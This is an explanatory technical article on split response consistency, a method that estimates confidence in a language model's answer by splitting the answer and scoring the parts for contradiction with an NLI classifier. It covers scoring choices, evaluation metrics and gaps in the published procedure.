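# Contradiction between parts of a model's answer as a signal of uncertainty

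## Why contradiction can signal a wrong answer

Language models write fluent text whether or not it is true, but readers can detect some errors without looking anything up, because the text contradicts itself. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The prompt contains a passage about the Normans, which places Normandy in France and mentions raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway, followed by the question of which country Normandy is in. The example answer reads, "Normandy is located in Denmark. Normandy is located in Iceland." The answer gives two countries when the question calls for one, so even a reader who knows no geography can tell that something is wrong.

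Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research turned this observation into a numerical feature called split response consistency (SRC). They cut an answer into two parts in several different ways, score how strongly the parts contradict each other each time, and keep the highest score. They then use this score, along with other measurements, to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

### What a contradiction proves

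If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. The contradiction does not show which one, and both may be false, as in the Normandy answer. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had ChatGPT write two alternative sentences for the same spot in a text. When the two sentences contradicted each other, both were false in 63.1% of cases, so keeping the more plausible one will usually still leave an error.

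An answer can be free of contradictions and still be false. "Normandy is located in Denmark. It has a long coast" is consistent, though its first sentence is false. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, show the same problem across ten answers to the question of why the plague of Athens was so devastating. The answers included "a large flock of birds" and the unfinished "because they were", and most were poor, yet an uncertainty measure based on contradiction was low.

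Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones contradict themselves. If an answer counts as right only when all of it is true, a contradiction proves that the answer is wrong. Of the 90 answers without a contradiction, 60 are right, so finding no contradiction raises the probability that an answer is right only from 0.60 to 0.67.

This reasoning applies only to real contradictions, which are hard to identify in ordinary language. "Lapland is located in Finland. Lapland is located in Sweden" has the same form as the Normandy answer, but both sentences are true because Lapland extends across the border. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) discuss another difficulty in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The statements that a boat sank in the Pacific and that a boat sank in the Atlantic conflict only if they describe the same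 sinking. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how models that handle both images and text behave, therefore uses strict annotation rules. Two claims count as a contradiction only if they concern the same object under the same conditions and at the same time, they cannot both be true, and the model has not withdrawn either of them in its answer. A model that writes "Denmark" and then corrects it to "France" has not contradicted itself in this sense.

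### How a program recognises a contradiction

The usual tool for detecting contradiction is a classifier called a natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for three classes: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. In their instructions to annotators, Bowman and colleagues illustrated the classes with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field". Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

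The contradiction probability is the probability that an NLI model assigns to the contradiction class for a pair of texts. Swapping the premise and hypothesis can change this probability, even though contradiction is symmetric in logic, because the model classifies the hypothesis in light of the premise.

An NLI model can judge whether two statements about Normandy's location contradict each other without having learned where Normandy is. Lin and colleagues point out that NLI is a much simpler task than answering questions, so the classifier can be far smaller than the model it checks. But its judgments depend on its training data, where the texts are much shorter than half of a long answer. The corpus that Bowman and colleagues built has about 570,000 sentence pairs, with premises averaging 14 tokens (roughly, words) and hypotheses averaging 8. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence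 Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) adds 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing, with premises averaging 22 words.

The Bowman corpus also dealt with the boat problem by having annotators write about a single photographed scene. A classifier trained on such pairs may learn to treat any two sentences as descriptions of the same thing. That assumption suits an answer about Normandy but could cause errors on an answer that compares two regions. The human labels are also open to dispute, since all five annotators agreed on 58% of the pairs that five people labelled.

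### From contradiction to confidence

A fluent statement that is false, or that its source does not support, is called a hallucination, but the word has no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on the subject and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose reserving the word for wrong answers given without any sign of doubt, and they separate errors that can be corrected by rewording the question from errors that persist under every rewording. Under their definition, "I don't know" is not a hallucination, although a grader with an answer key would mark it wrong. It also contains no contradiction. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) lists contradiction as a separate type of hallucination, regardless of the facts.

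SRC has the narrower purpose of helping to estimate confidence. Lin and colleagues define uncertainty, U(x), for a prompt x, and confidence, C(x, s), for a particular answer s to that prompt. If a model answers "France" eight times out of ten and "Denmark" twice, the prompt has a single uncertainty, but "France" deserves more confidence than "Denmark". Uncertainty also need not mean error. A model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could fairly say 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

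Pedapati and colleagues aim to estimate the probability that a model's answer reaches a set threshold of similarity to a reference answer, measured by word overlap. A rule like this grades the answer as a whole, so an answer can contain a false sentence and still count as correct. For example, "Normandy is located in France. Normandy is located in Denmark" contains a falsehood, but a lenient grader could accept it because it names the right country.

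They also assume black-box access, which means the user can send prompts and read answers but see nothing else. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) contrasts this with grey-box access, where the user also sees the probability of each word, and white-box access, where the user can inspect the model's internal states. Many commercial models offer only black-box access. The usual workaround is to sample several answers. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and disagreement between them may indicate that the model is uncertain. If the user turns the randomness off, the answers all come out alike and there is no disagreement to measure.

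*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) sorts black-box methods into those that ask the model how confident it is and those that analyse how its answers vary. Looking for contradictions within a single answer fits neither group well. It requires no self-assessment and no further calls to the language model.

A contradiction probability is still not a confidence. To get from one to the other, Pedapati and colleagues use logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability:

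p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training fits the weights to a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Pedapati and colleagues use 1,000 such answers. If the contradiction probability c is the only feature and training gives z = 1.5 − 3c, an answer with c = 0.95 gets a confidence of 0.21, and one with c = 0.05 gets 0.79. Even an answer with c = 0 gets only 0.82, because many consistent answers in the training set were wrong.

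### Grading a confidence estimate

Three measures are common in this literature, and a set of five invented answers can explain them all. The last column gives the accuracy if a user keeps only the answer in that row and those above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Accuracy of answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | yes | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.60 |

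AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, and in the sixth it has 0.4 while the wrong answer has 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

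A signal that is rarely present has a low AUROC even if it never raises a false alarm. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the check ranked 10 of the 40 wrong answers below every correct one. The other 30 tied with the correct answers, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The check's AUROC is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as a user discards answers, starting with the least confident. From the bottom of the table up, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, dips to 0.67 and then reaches 1.00. The average of the five values, 0.80, approximates the area under the curve, or AUARC. Discarding answers at random would give an average AUARC of 0.60, and a perfect ranking would give 0.87. Both figures depend on how often the language model is right, so an AUARC means little without the base accuracy. In a real case, Lin and colleagues raised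 a LLaMA model's accuracy on trivia questions from 62% to about 90% by keeping only the half of its answers that one of their measures ranked highest.

Unlike those two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right seven times out of ten. It groups answers with similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the two lower answers have an average confidence of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.15. The three upper answers have an average confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that the result depends on the width of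 the bins.

A method can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Dividing all five confidences by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but raises the ECE to 0.54. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 lowers the ECE to zero, but the AUROC falls to 0.5.

### From summaries to single answers

A contradiction can occur between two parts of one answer, between answers sampled separately for the same prompt, or within the prompt itself. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) deals with the last kind, having a model search a supplied document for sentences that conflict.

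The approach began with summaries. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference (NLI) models to pick the summary that its source document best supported, but in their final test the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed much of the problem to the length of the texts. In one example, an NLI model given a whole document and its summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document did not support one sentence of the summary. When the texts were compared sentence by sentence, that sentence scored at most 0.04. Manakul and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answer with further answers sampled from the same model instead of a source document, a method that the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) still includes. Pedapati and colleagues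 (2024) compared one part of an answer with the other part.

A summary is judged against its source document, so if the two conflict, the summary is wrong. Neither another answer from the same model nor the rest of the same answer provides such a standard, so a conflict there shows only that at least one of the two conflicting statements is false. Every sentence of a summary should also follow from the document, which is why Falke and Laban and their colleagues scored entailment. The second half of an answer normally adds something to the first, so the expected label is neutral, and only contradiction points to an error.

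## Scoring the contradiction between two parts of an answer

Suppose a language model answers a question about Normandy with four sentences: "Normandy is a region of France. Vikings settled there in the tenth century. They came mainly from Denmark and Norway. Normandy is located in Denmark." The first and last sentences conflict. To score a single split of this answer, a program separates it into sentences and assigns them at random to two parts, with at least one sentence in each. One draw might produce these parts:

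| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Normandy is a region of France. They came mainly from Denmark and Norway. |
| B | Vikings settled there in the tenth century. Normandy is located in Denmark. |

The program then gives an NLI model A as the premise and B as the hypothesis, and records the contradiction probability as the score. The score should be high here because the two conflicting claims about Normandy's location are in different parts. If both claims were in the same part, nothing in the other part would conflict with them, and the score should be low. SRC therefore repeats the procedure with other splits and keeps the highest score.

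Pedapati and colleagues call their NLI model deberta-large-nli but do not identify the exact version. DeBERTa is a language model that analyses text instead of writing it. Theirs may be the large version that Microsoft fine-tuned on MNLI, the corpus by Williams, Nangia and Bowman.

### Three classes or two

An NLI model first produces three numbers called logits, one for each class. A logit can take any value, and a higher one means a more probable class. The softmax function turns the logits for entailment (z_e), neutral (z_n) and contradiction (z_c) into probabilities that add up to 1. With all three classes, the contradiction probability is

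P₃ = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_e) + e^(z_n) + e^(z_c))

Manakul and colleagues, who compare separately sampled answers, leave out the neutral class:

P₂ = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_e) + e^(z_c))

The two formulas can give very different results when the texts are largely unrelated. Suppose one part is about Vikings and the other about cheese, and the logits are −2 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 4 for neutral. The exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 54.598. The three-class formula gives a contradiction probability of 0.368 / 55.101, or about 0.007, and a neutral probability of 0.99. The two-class formula leaves out the neutral class, so the contradiction probability is 0.368 / 0.503, or about 0.73.

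P₂ depends only on the difference between the contradiction and entailment logits, which is 1 here. For unrelated texts this difference means little, since neither class fits. Swapping the two logits would lower P₂ from 0.73 to 0.27, while P₃ would stay below 0.01. Dropping the neutral class therefore spreads the scores of unrelated pairs across the scale, so some of them look like contradictions.

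Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, defend the two-class formula for checking long answers against other sampled answers. They argue that neutral sentences are mostly irrelevant, and that removing the neutral score amplifies the lean towards entailment or contradiction without reversing it. The second claim is true of any single pair, but the ranking of different pairs can still change, and AUROC depends entirely on that ranking. For example, a pair with logits of 0 for entailment, 0.8 for contradiction and 0 for neutral has a P₃ of 0.53 and a P₂ of 0.69. The three-class formula ranks it far above the pair about Vikings and cheese, while the two-class formula ranks it slightly below.

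Luo and colleagues still use the neutral class to decide which sentences to skip or break up. They first average a sentence's three-class probabilities over the other sampled answers. If neutral is highest and the entailment and contradiction probabilities differ by 0.1 or less, they skip the sentence as irrelevant. If neutral is highest but the gap is larger, they break the sentence into separate facts and score each with the two-class formula. In the example about Vikings and cheese, the gap is only 0.004, so their rule would skip the sentence. They also tried giving such sentences a fixed uncertainty of 0.5, and adding the neutral probability to the uncertainty at half weight. Both versions tracked factual accuracy less well than the full method.

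The three-class formula seems better for SRC because new information is normal within one answer. When a method compares separate answers, a claim that the other answers never mention may deserve some suspicion, and the two-class formula can give it a middling score. Pedapati and colleagues refer to the model's contradiction probability, which suggests three classes, but they give no formula.

The choice of model can limit which score is available. According to Hugging Face's download page *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, that NLI model was trained on all three labels but no longer has a neutral output, so its users can compute only P₂. The order of the outputs also varies. On Hugging Face, *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* lists entailment, neutral and contradiction, whereas *nli-deberta-v3-large* lists contradiction, entailment and neutral. A program written for the first model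 and run with the second would use the neutral probability as the contradiction probability. In the example about Vikings and cheese, it would record 0.99 instead of 0.007.

### The order of the two parts

The order of the parts matters because P(contradiction | A, B), with A as the premise, can differ from P(contradiction | B, A). *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) includes a small test of this with sentences about mathematics, in which 49 of 495 contradictions were not symmetric. The judges were large language models, so the rate for a small classifier such as DeBERTa could differ.

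Training gives one reason to expect the score to change when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. In the corpus by Bowman and colleagues, premises are nearly twice as long as hypotheses on average, but a random split can pair a one-sentence premise with a five-sentence hypothesis. Order also affects pronouns. If the premise names Normandy and the hypothesis begins "It has a long coast", the model receives the name before the pronoun, as a reader would. Swapping the parts puts the pronoun first.

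Related methods differ in which text they use as the premise. To check a sentence against another sampled answer, Manakul and colleagues use the other answer as the premise, while Luo and colleagues use the sentence. The input order also varies between models. The example code for DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli puts the premise first, but the larger model without a neutral output takes the hypothesis first, because it tests whether the second text supports the first.

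A program can score one direction only, or score both and take the mean or the maximum. This choice can matter a lot. In an invented example, the model scores the real contradiction 0.90 with A as the premise and 0.40 with B, and the harmless pair 0.10 with A as the premise and 0.60 with B.

| Rule | Real contradiction | Harmless pair | Model runs per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as premise | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
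| B as premise | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Mean of both | 0.65 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Maximum of both | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2 |

Using B alone as the premise ranks the pairs wrongly. Averaging the two directions reduces the effect of an error in one of them. Taking the maximum catches a conflict that the model detects in only one direction, but it also keeps a false alarm from either direction. SRC already takes a maximum over splits, so a second maximum would add another source of false alarms. Pedapati and colleagues do not compare these options.

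### Pronouns and unclear references

In the Normandy split, "They came mainly from Denmark and Norway" is separated from the mention of the Vikings and follows a sentence about a region instead. Random splitting often separates pronouns from the words they refer to, which leaves the NLI model without the context it needs to interpret them.

In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how NLI models handle texts that may not be about the same thing. They paired factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages on other subjects and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand. In one pair, the claim was that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001, and the Wikipedia sentence said that "he" debuted in 2009. An NLI model predicted contradiction, although the sentence does not show who "he" is.

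Chen and colleagues then trained the T5-large model on several NLI corpora and tested it on these pairs. After training on MNLI, it found 94% of the real contradictions, but only 11% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were real. Training on five corpora together raised that share to 16%. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model given eight worked examples, raised it to 37% but found only 59% of the real contradictions.

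Chen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing only pairs that another NLI model had already labelled as entailment or contradiction, and just 66 of the 1,143 were real contradictions. The two parts of an answer usually share a subject, so such mismatches should be less common in SRC. SRC also passes on a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, so the ranking of the pairs matters more than the number of false alarms. The model trained on MNLI had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating contradictions from the other pairs, so real contradictions usually received higher probabilities, even though the model wrongly labelled many other pairs as contradictions.

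Chen and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They removed training pairs labelled as entailment or contradiction whose texts shared few words, since annotators had probably assumed both texts described the same scene. With the five corpora, the share of predicted contradictions that were real rose from 16% to 20%, while the share of real contradictions found fell from 92% to 85%.

### Contradictions within one document

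A test on legal documents comes closer to SRC, because the contradictions lie within a single text. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 documents for an invented aerospace company and insert contradictions into them. They used an NLI model trained on MNLI to compare sentences from the same document. The NLI model found 81.6% of the contradictions, but only about 37% of the contradictions it reported were real.

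Their percentages imply the following counts for the 100 sentence pairs in the test, 38 of which were real contradictions:

| Method | Contradictions found (of 38) | False alarms (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 31 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 |
| Both combined | 34 | 4 |

The 52 false alarms overstate the problem for ordinary text. Mantravadi and colleagues built the test set partly from pairs their detectors had flagged, so it was likely to include the NLI model's own mistakes. They also compared single sentences, while SRC compares parts that may contain several.

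A general language model may be a better judge than a small NLI model, but how well it does depends on the task. GPT-4o did fairly well when Mantravadi and colleagues gave it two sentences to compare. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), language models had to detect contradictions in collections of documents, and their accuracy on contradictions within a single document ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and the prompt. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both tests. Scoring each split would also take more compute with a language model than with an NLI model.

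### Dates, numbers and changes over time

Numbers and dates are easy to compare but hard to interpret, because two different values may refer to different times or events. One of the legal documents stated that summaries go automatically to the opposing party once submitted. Another sentence required two people to approve them before submission. The annotators found no contradiction because approval comes first, but the combined detector reported one.

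A random split can make this problem worse. For example, this invented answer is consistent: "In 1950 the town was small. There were 9,000 inhabitants. By 2020 it had grown. There were 14,000 inhabitants." But if the first and fourth sentences form one part, that part appears to give the town 14,000 inhabitants in 1950, while the other part gives 9,000 and then mentions growth by 2020. An NLI model could reasonably report a contradiction between these parts, but the split would have caused it. Cutting the answer once in the middle would keep each number with its date.

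Answers that report other people's views pose a similar difficulty. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) lists discourse structure among the features that an NLI model misread as contradiction. The model also treated accusations as facts. When a sentence said that a sales associate had accused a girl of stealing, the model inferred that the girl stole. If an answer went on to say that she had taken nothing, the same mistake could make a consistent story look contradictory. The model also sometimes treated an expected event as if it had happened, which could produce a false conflict with a later sentence saying that the event was cancelled.

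### Several sentences and long answers

NLI models learn mostly from short pairs, so a part with several sentences is unfamiliar input. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) tests what happens when a hypothesis contains several facts. It breaks each hypothesis into separate facts, has an NLI model judge them one by one, and combines the results by fixed logical rules. Overall performance was 0.61 to 0.79 percentage points lower than when the models judged whole sentences. For hypotheses with several facts, the method found more of the contradictions, but the models also tended to predict contradiction too often. Breaking both parts of an answer into small pieces would therefore not necessarily make SRC more accurate.

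Keeping the parts whole carries the opposite risk: a single conflict between two long parts could be missed among many consistent sentences, as the unsupported sentence was in the summary that Laban and colleagues examined. None of these studies measured how often either error occurs with randomly divided answers.

Very long answers may not fit into the model. DeBERTa models commonly accept 512 tokens, which the premise and hypothesis have to share. The example code for DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli truncates longer input without stopping the program. If one of two conflicting sentences is cut, the model can't detect the contradiction. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports this kind of error in summaries. The NLI model failed to flag summaries with a single altered fact because the relevant passage had been cut from the source text.

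Dividing long texts into smaller pieces helped in that study but required about twenty times as much computation by the NLI model. Luo and colleagues similarly divide a long text into overlapping windows, score each one, and keep the window with the highest entailment probability. SRC would have to keep the window with the highest contradiction probability instead, and would need to divide both parts if both were long.

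Very short texts also cause errors. In the question-answering test of *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, the NLI model wrongly flagged correct answers that were only a name or a number, such as "two", because they contained too little to confirm. Splitting an answer could also leave one part with only a fragment like this.

### What the published procedure leaves open

Pedapati and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The July 2025 version includes pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-plain language, which clarifies some points about SRC but makes others less clear. They link to the code they used for competing methods, but not to code for SRC.

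The pseudocode splits each answer five times. It does not make clear whether a sentence can go into either part regardless of its position. The text describes a random split, but the pseudocode stores the split as "index", which suggests a single cut at a random point. The answer about the town shows why this matters, since a single cut keeps the sentences in order and breaks fewer connections between them.

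It is also unclear which part is the premise. The pseudocode uses "the probability that chunk2 entails chunks1", which would make the second part the premise. But the text describes contradiction, and SRC keeps the highest value. The highest entailment probability would come from the split whose parts agree most, which is the opposite of what SRC is meant to find. "Entails" is therefore probably a slip, and the order of the parts in the same line may be unreliable too.

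According to the pseudocode, the program generates one new answer for SRC by nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from a small set of the most probable ones, but elsewhere Pedapati and colleagues write that they use five generations for each of their methods. They also draw five further answers to decide whether the model got the question right, so the answer that SRC splits may differ from the answers they grade. In that case, the score measures how the model tends to respond to the prompt, and only indirectly whether a particular answer is correct. A user who wants to know whether to trust an answer they have been given should split that answer.

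The paper's description of its method is least complete for short answers. Pedapati and colleagues require at least two sentences, and the Normandy example has exactly two, but they also say they remove responses with fewer than three. They do not say whether they remove the whole question from the experiment or only the SRC score. They ask the model for an answer of fewer than five words on three of their four question-answering datasets and for a succinct one on the fourth, so most answers should be too short to split.

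Pedapati and colleagues probably kept the questions with short answers and gave the SRC feature a substitute value, which they do not state. Dropping them would have left few questions, but the datasets contain between 7,830 and 10,600 each. Zero would be a poor substitute because it would treat an answer that cannot be tested like one that passed the test. It would be better to use the average score from the training data and add a second feature that marks the answer as too short.

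### Averaging over several sampled answers

A program can also apply SRC to several answers to the same prompt. It splits each answer separately, keeps the highest contradiction probability S_j for answer j, and averages the results over the m answers that are long enough:

S̄ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_m) / m

Averaging SRC scores over several answers makes the feature depend less on which answer the model happens to give. Suppose a model gives five answers. Four have scores of 0.95, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, and the fifth has only one sentence, so it is left out. The average is 0.30. If the program had sampled only one of the four scored answers, it would have recorded 0.95 a quarter of the time and 0.10 or less otherwise.

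Averaging also makes the feature less specific. The answer with a score of 0.95 should get less confidence than the other three, but all four share the average of 0.30. A confidence model could use both the answer's own score, as evidence about that answer, and the average, as evidence about the prompt. With five splits per answer, the four usable answers require 20 runs of the NLI model, or 40 if the program scores both directions. The language model must also generate the additional answers, unless it has already done so for other features.

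The average SRC score does not measure whether answers agree with one another. If five answers each named a different country for Normandy but were internally consistent, their average could still be close to zero.

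## Taking the highest score over many splits

SRC scores several splits of an answer and keeps only the highest score. If the program tries K splits, and split k has part A_k as the premise and part B_k as the hypothesis, the feature is

S = max { P(contradiction | A₁, B₁), …, P(contradiction | A_K, B_K) }

Pedapati and colleagues call this feature "SRC Minimum Value", although they define it as the highest contradiction probability. The name makes sense if "minimum" refers to consistency, calculated as one minus the contradiction probability. Splits with contradiction probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.30 have consistencies of 0.90, 0.15 and 0.70, so the split with the highest contradiction probability also has the lowest consistency. Taking the lowest contradiction probability, as the name might suggest, would give 0.10 and miss the conflict.

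The argument for taking the highest score is that a single real contradiction makes an answer at least partly false, and a low score on a split that keeps the conflicting sentences together is no evidence against that contradiction. The drawback is that if the NLI model wrongly gives one split a high score, that score can become the score for the whole answer.

### How many splits are needed

An answer with n sentences can be split into two non-empty parts in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. Each sentence can go into either part, which gives 2^n assignments, but two of these leave a part empty and the rest count each split twice. If the answer can only be cut between two consecutive sentences, there are n − 1 possible splits. Comparing every pair of single sentences takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons.

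| Sentences | Partitions | Cuts that keep the order | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 511 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 19 | 190 |

Scoring half a million partitions of a twenty-sentence answer would be absurd, but a handful is enough to separate most conflicts. Take two sentences that contradict each other. To count the partitions that separate them, put one in each part and let the other n − 2 sentences go anywhere, which gives 2^(n−2) partitions. The chance that a random partition separates the two is therefore

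2^(n−2) / (2^(n−1) − 1)

A random split separates the contradictory pair with probability 4/7, or 0.57, in a four-sentence answer and 256/511, just over one half, in a ten-sentence answer. The probability that five random splits all fail to separate the pair is (3/7)^5, or 1.4%, for four sentences and about 3% for ten. If the program uses five different splits on a four-sentence answer, at least one must separate the pair, because only three of the seven possible splits keep it together.

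Choosing the splits deliberately is better still. For example, ten sentences can be numbered from 0 to 9 in four-digit binary. Each digit position then gives one split, with the sentences that have a 0 there in one part and those that have a 1 in the other. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so these four splits separate every pair of sentences.

The calculation changes if SRC keeps the sentences in order and cuts once at a random point, which the description by Pedapati and colleagues does not rule out. Every cut separates the first sentence from the last, but only one cut separates any given pair of neighbours. In a ten-sentence answer, five random cuts would fail to separate two conflicting neighbours 55% of the time. A program that cuts this way should try all nine cuts, which together separate every pair.

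### All seven splits of a four-sentence answer

The answer about Normandy from the previous section has four sentences:

1. Normandy is a region of France.
2. Vikings settled there in the tenth century.
3. They came mainly from Denmark and Norway.
4. Normandy is located in Denmark.

Sentences 1 and 4 conflict. The table gives invented scores for all seven partitions of this answer, and for the same partitions of a consistent answer in which sentence 4 reads "Normandy has a long coast."

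| Part A | Part B | Separates 1 and 4? | Score, contradictory answer | Score, harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | yes | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | no | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | no | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | yes | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | yes | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | no | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The maximum is 0.93 for the contradictory answer and 0.64 for the harmless one. The 0.64 is an example of the error that a misplaced "They" might cause. The maximum still ranks these two answers correctly, but if a third answer contained a real conflict that the model scored at 0.60, it would rank as safer than the harmless one.

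The feature also varies by chance if the program draws its splits at random. With five independent draws, its value for the contradictory answer would be the full 0.93 in 54% of runs and at least 0.82 in 94%. In the remaining runs it would be 0.71, except in 1.4% of all runs, where it would be 0.12 or less. Fixing the splits in advance makes the score repeatable.

The low scores for splits that keep sentences 1 and 4 together are an assumption. In the last row, the premise contradicts itself, since it places Normandy both in France and in Denmark. NLI training pairs rarely have premises like this, so a model might give almost any score. A high score there would correctly flag the answer as contradictory, even though the contradiction is within the premise rather than between the premise and the hypothesis.

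### Conflicts among three or more sentences

Comparing all sentence pairs may seem simpler than splitting, but it would miss some contradictions, even though conflicts between two sentences are common in these examples. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example of three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot.

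All three partitions of this answer expose the conflict. If the premise is "8 or 9" and "not at 8", it implies that the train arrives at 9, which the remaining sentence denies. If the premise is only "8 or 9", the other part rules out both times.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that when an inconsistent set of claims is divided in two, either one part is itself inconsistent, or both are consistent and the conflict lies across the division. SRC depends on the second case. Larger conflicts are easier to divide, because they stay whole only if all their sentences land in the same part. In a ten-sentence answer, a random partition divides a three-sentence conflict with probability 384/511, or about 0.75, compared with about 0.50 for a two-sentence conflict.

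Even when a split separates the conflicting sentences, the NLI model may not detect the conflict, because it has to combine sentences to do so. People often miss such conflicts too. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* includes sets of three texts that conflict only when read together, and its annotators found the conflict in just 17 of 40. In one example, the Smith family takes every winter holiday in the tropics, enjoys skiing every winter, and allows itself one holiday a year. These statements may not actually conflict, since the Smiths might live near a ski slope.

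He and colleagues also construct an extreme case, which can be illustrated with a row of light switches. Each claim states whether one switch is in the same position as the next or in the opposite one, and the last claim compares the final switch with the first. The claims are consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. If the number is odd, every partition divides the conflict, but recognising the contradiction requires all the sentences together. An ordinary answer is unlikely to contain a contradiction like this.

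A different approach is to give the whole answer to a model trained to judge sets of sentences. Song and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it clearly outperformed GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024, on their test sets. They built those sets by the same rules as the training data, so the result may not carry over to ordinary answers.

### Longer parts can bury the conflict

Separating two conflicting sentences is easy, but it is harder for the NLI model to detect the conflict among all the other sentences. If a ten-sentence answer is split into two parts of five, there are 25 pairs of sentences between the parts, and perhaps only one pair conflicts. Most random splits also put several sentences on each side. Of the 511 ways to divide ten sentences into two parts, 456 leave at least three sentences on each side, and only 10 isolate a single sentence. Pedapati and colleagues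 describe their splits as of "reasonable size", which may rule out the one-sentence parts that would be easiest for the model.

The evidence on this comes mainly from older work on summaries and conversations. Laban and colleagues used an NLI model to check summaries against their source documents, and varied the size of the pieces they gave it. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing gives 50%. In each row, the program scored each piece of the summary by the piece of the document that best supported it, then averaged those scores.

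| Document piece | Summary piece | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole text | One sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two sentences | One sentence | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

The model trained only on MNLI was useful with short pieces but did little better than guessing without them. Adding VitaminC, a fact-checking corpus, to the training data almost removed the effect of piece length. The best size for SRC's parts may therefore depend on the NLI model, and if Pedapati and colleagues used one trained only on MNLI, long parts are a serious concern. These scores also measured entailment by a source document, which is a different task from SRC's.

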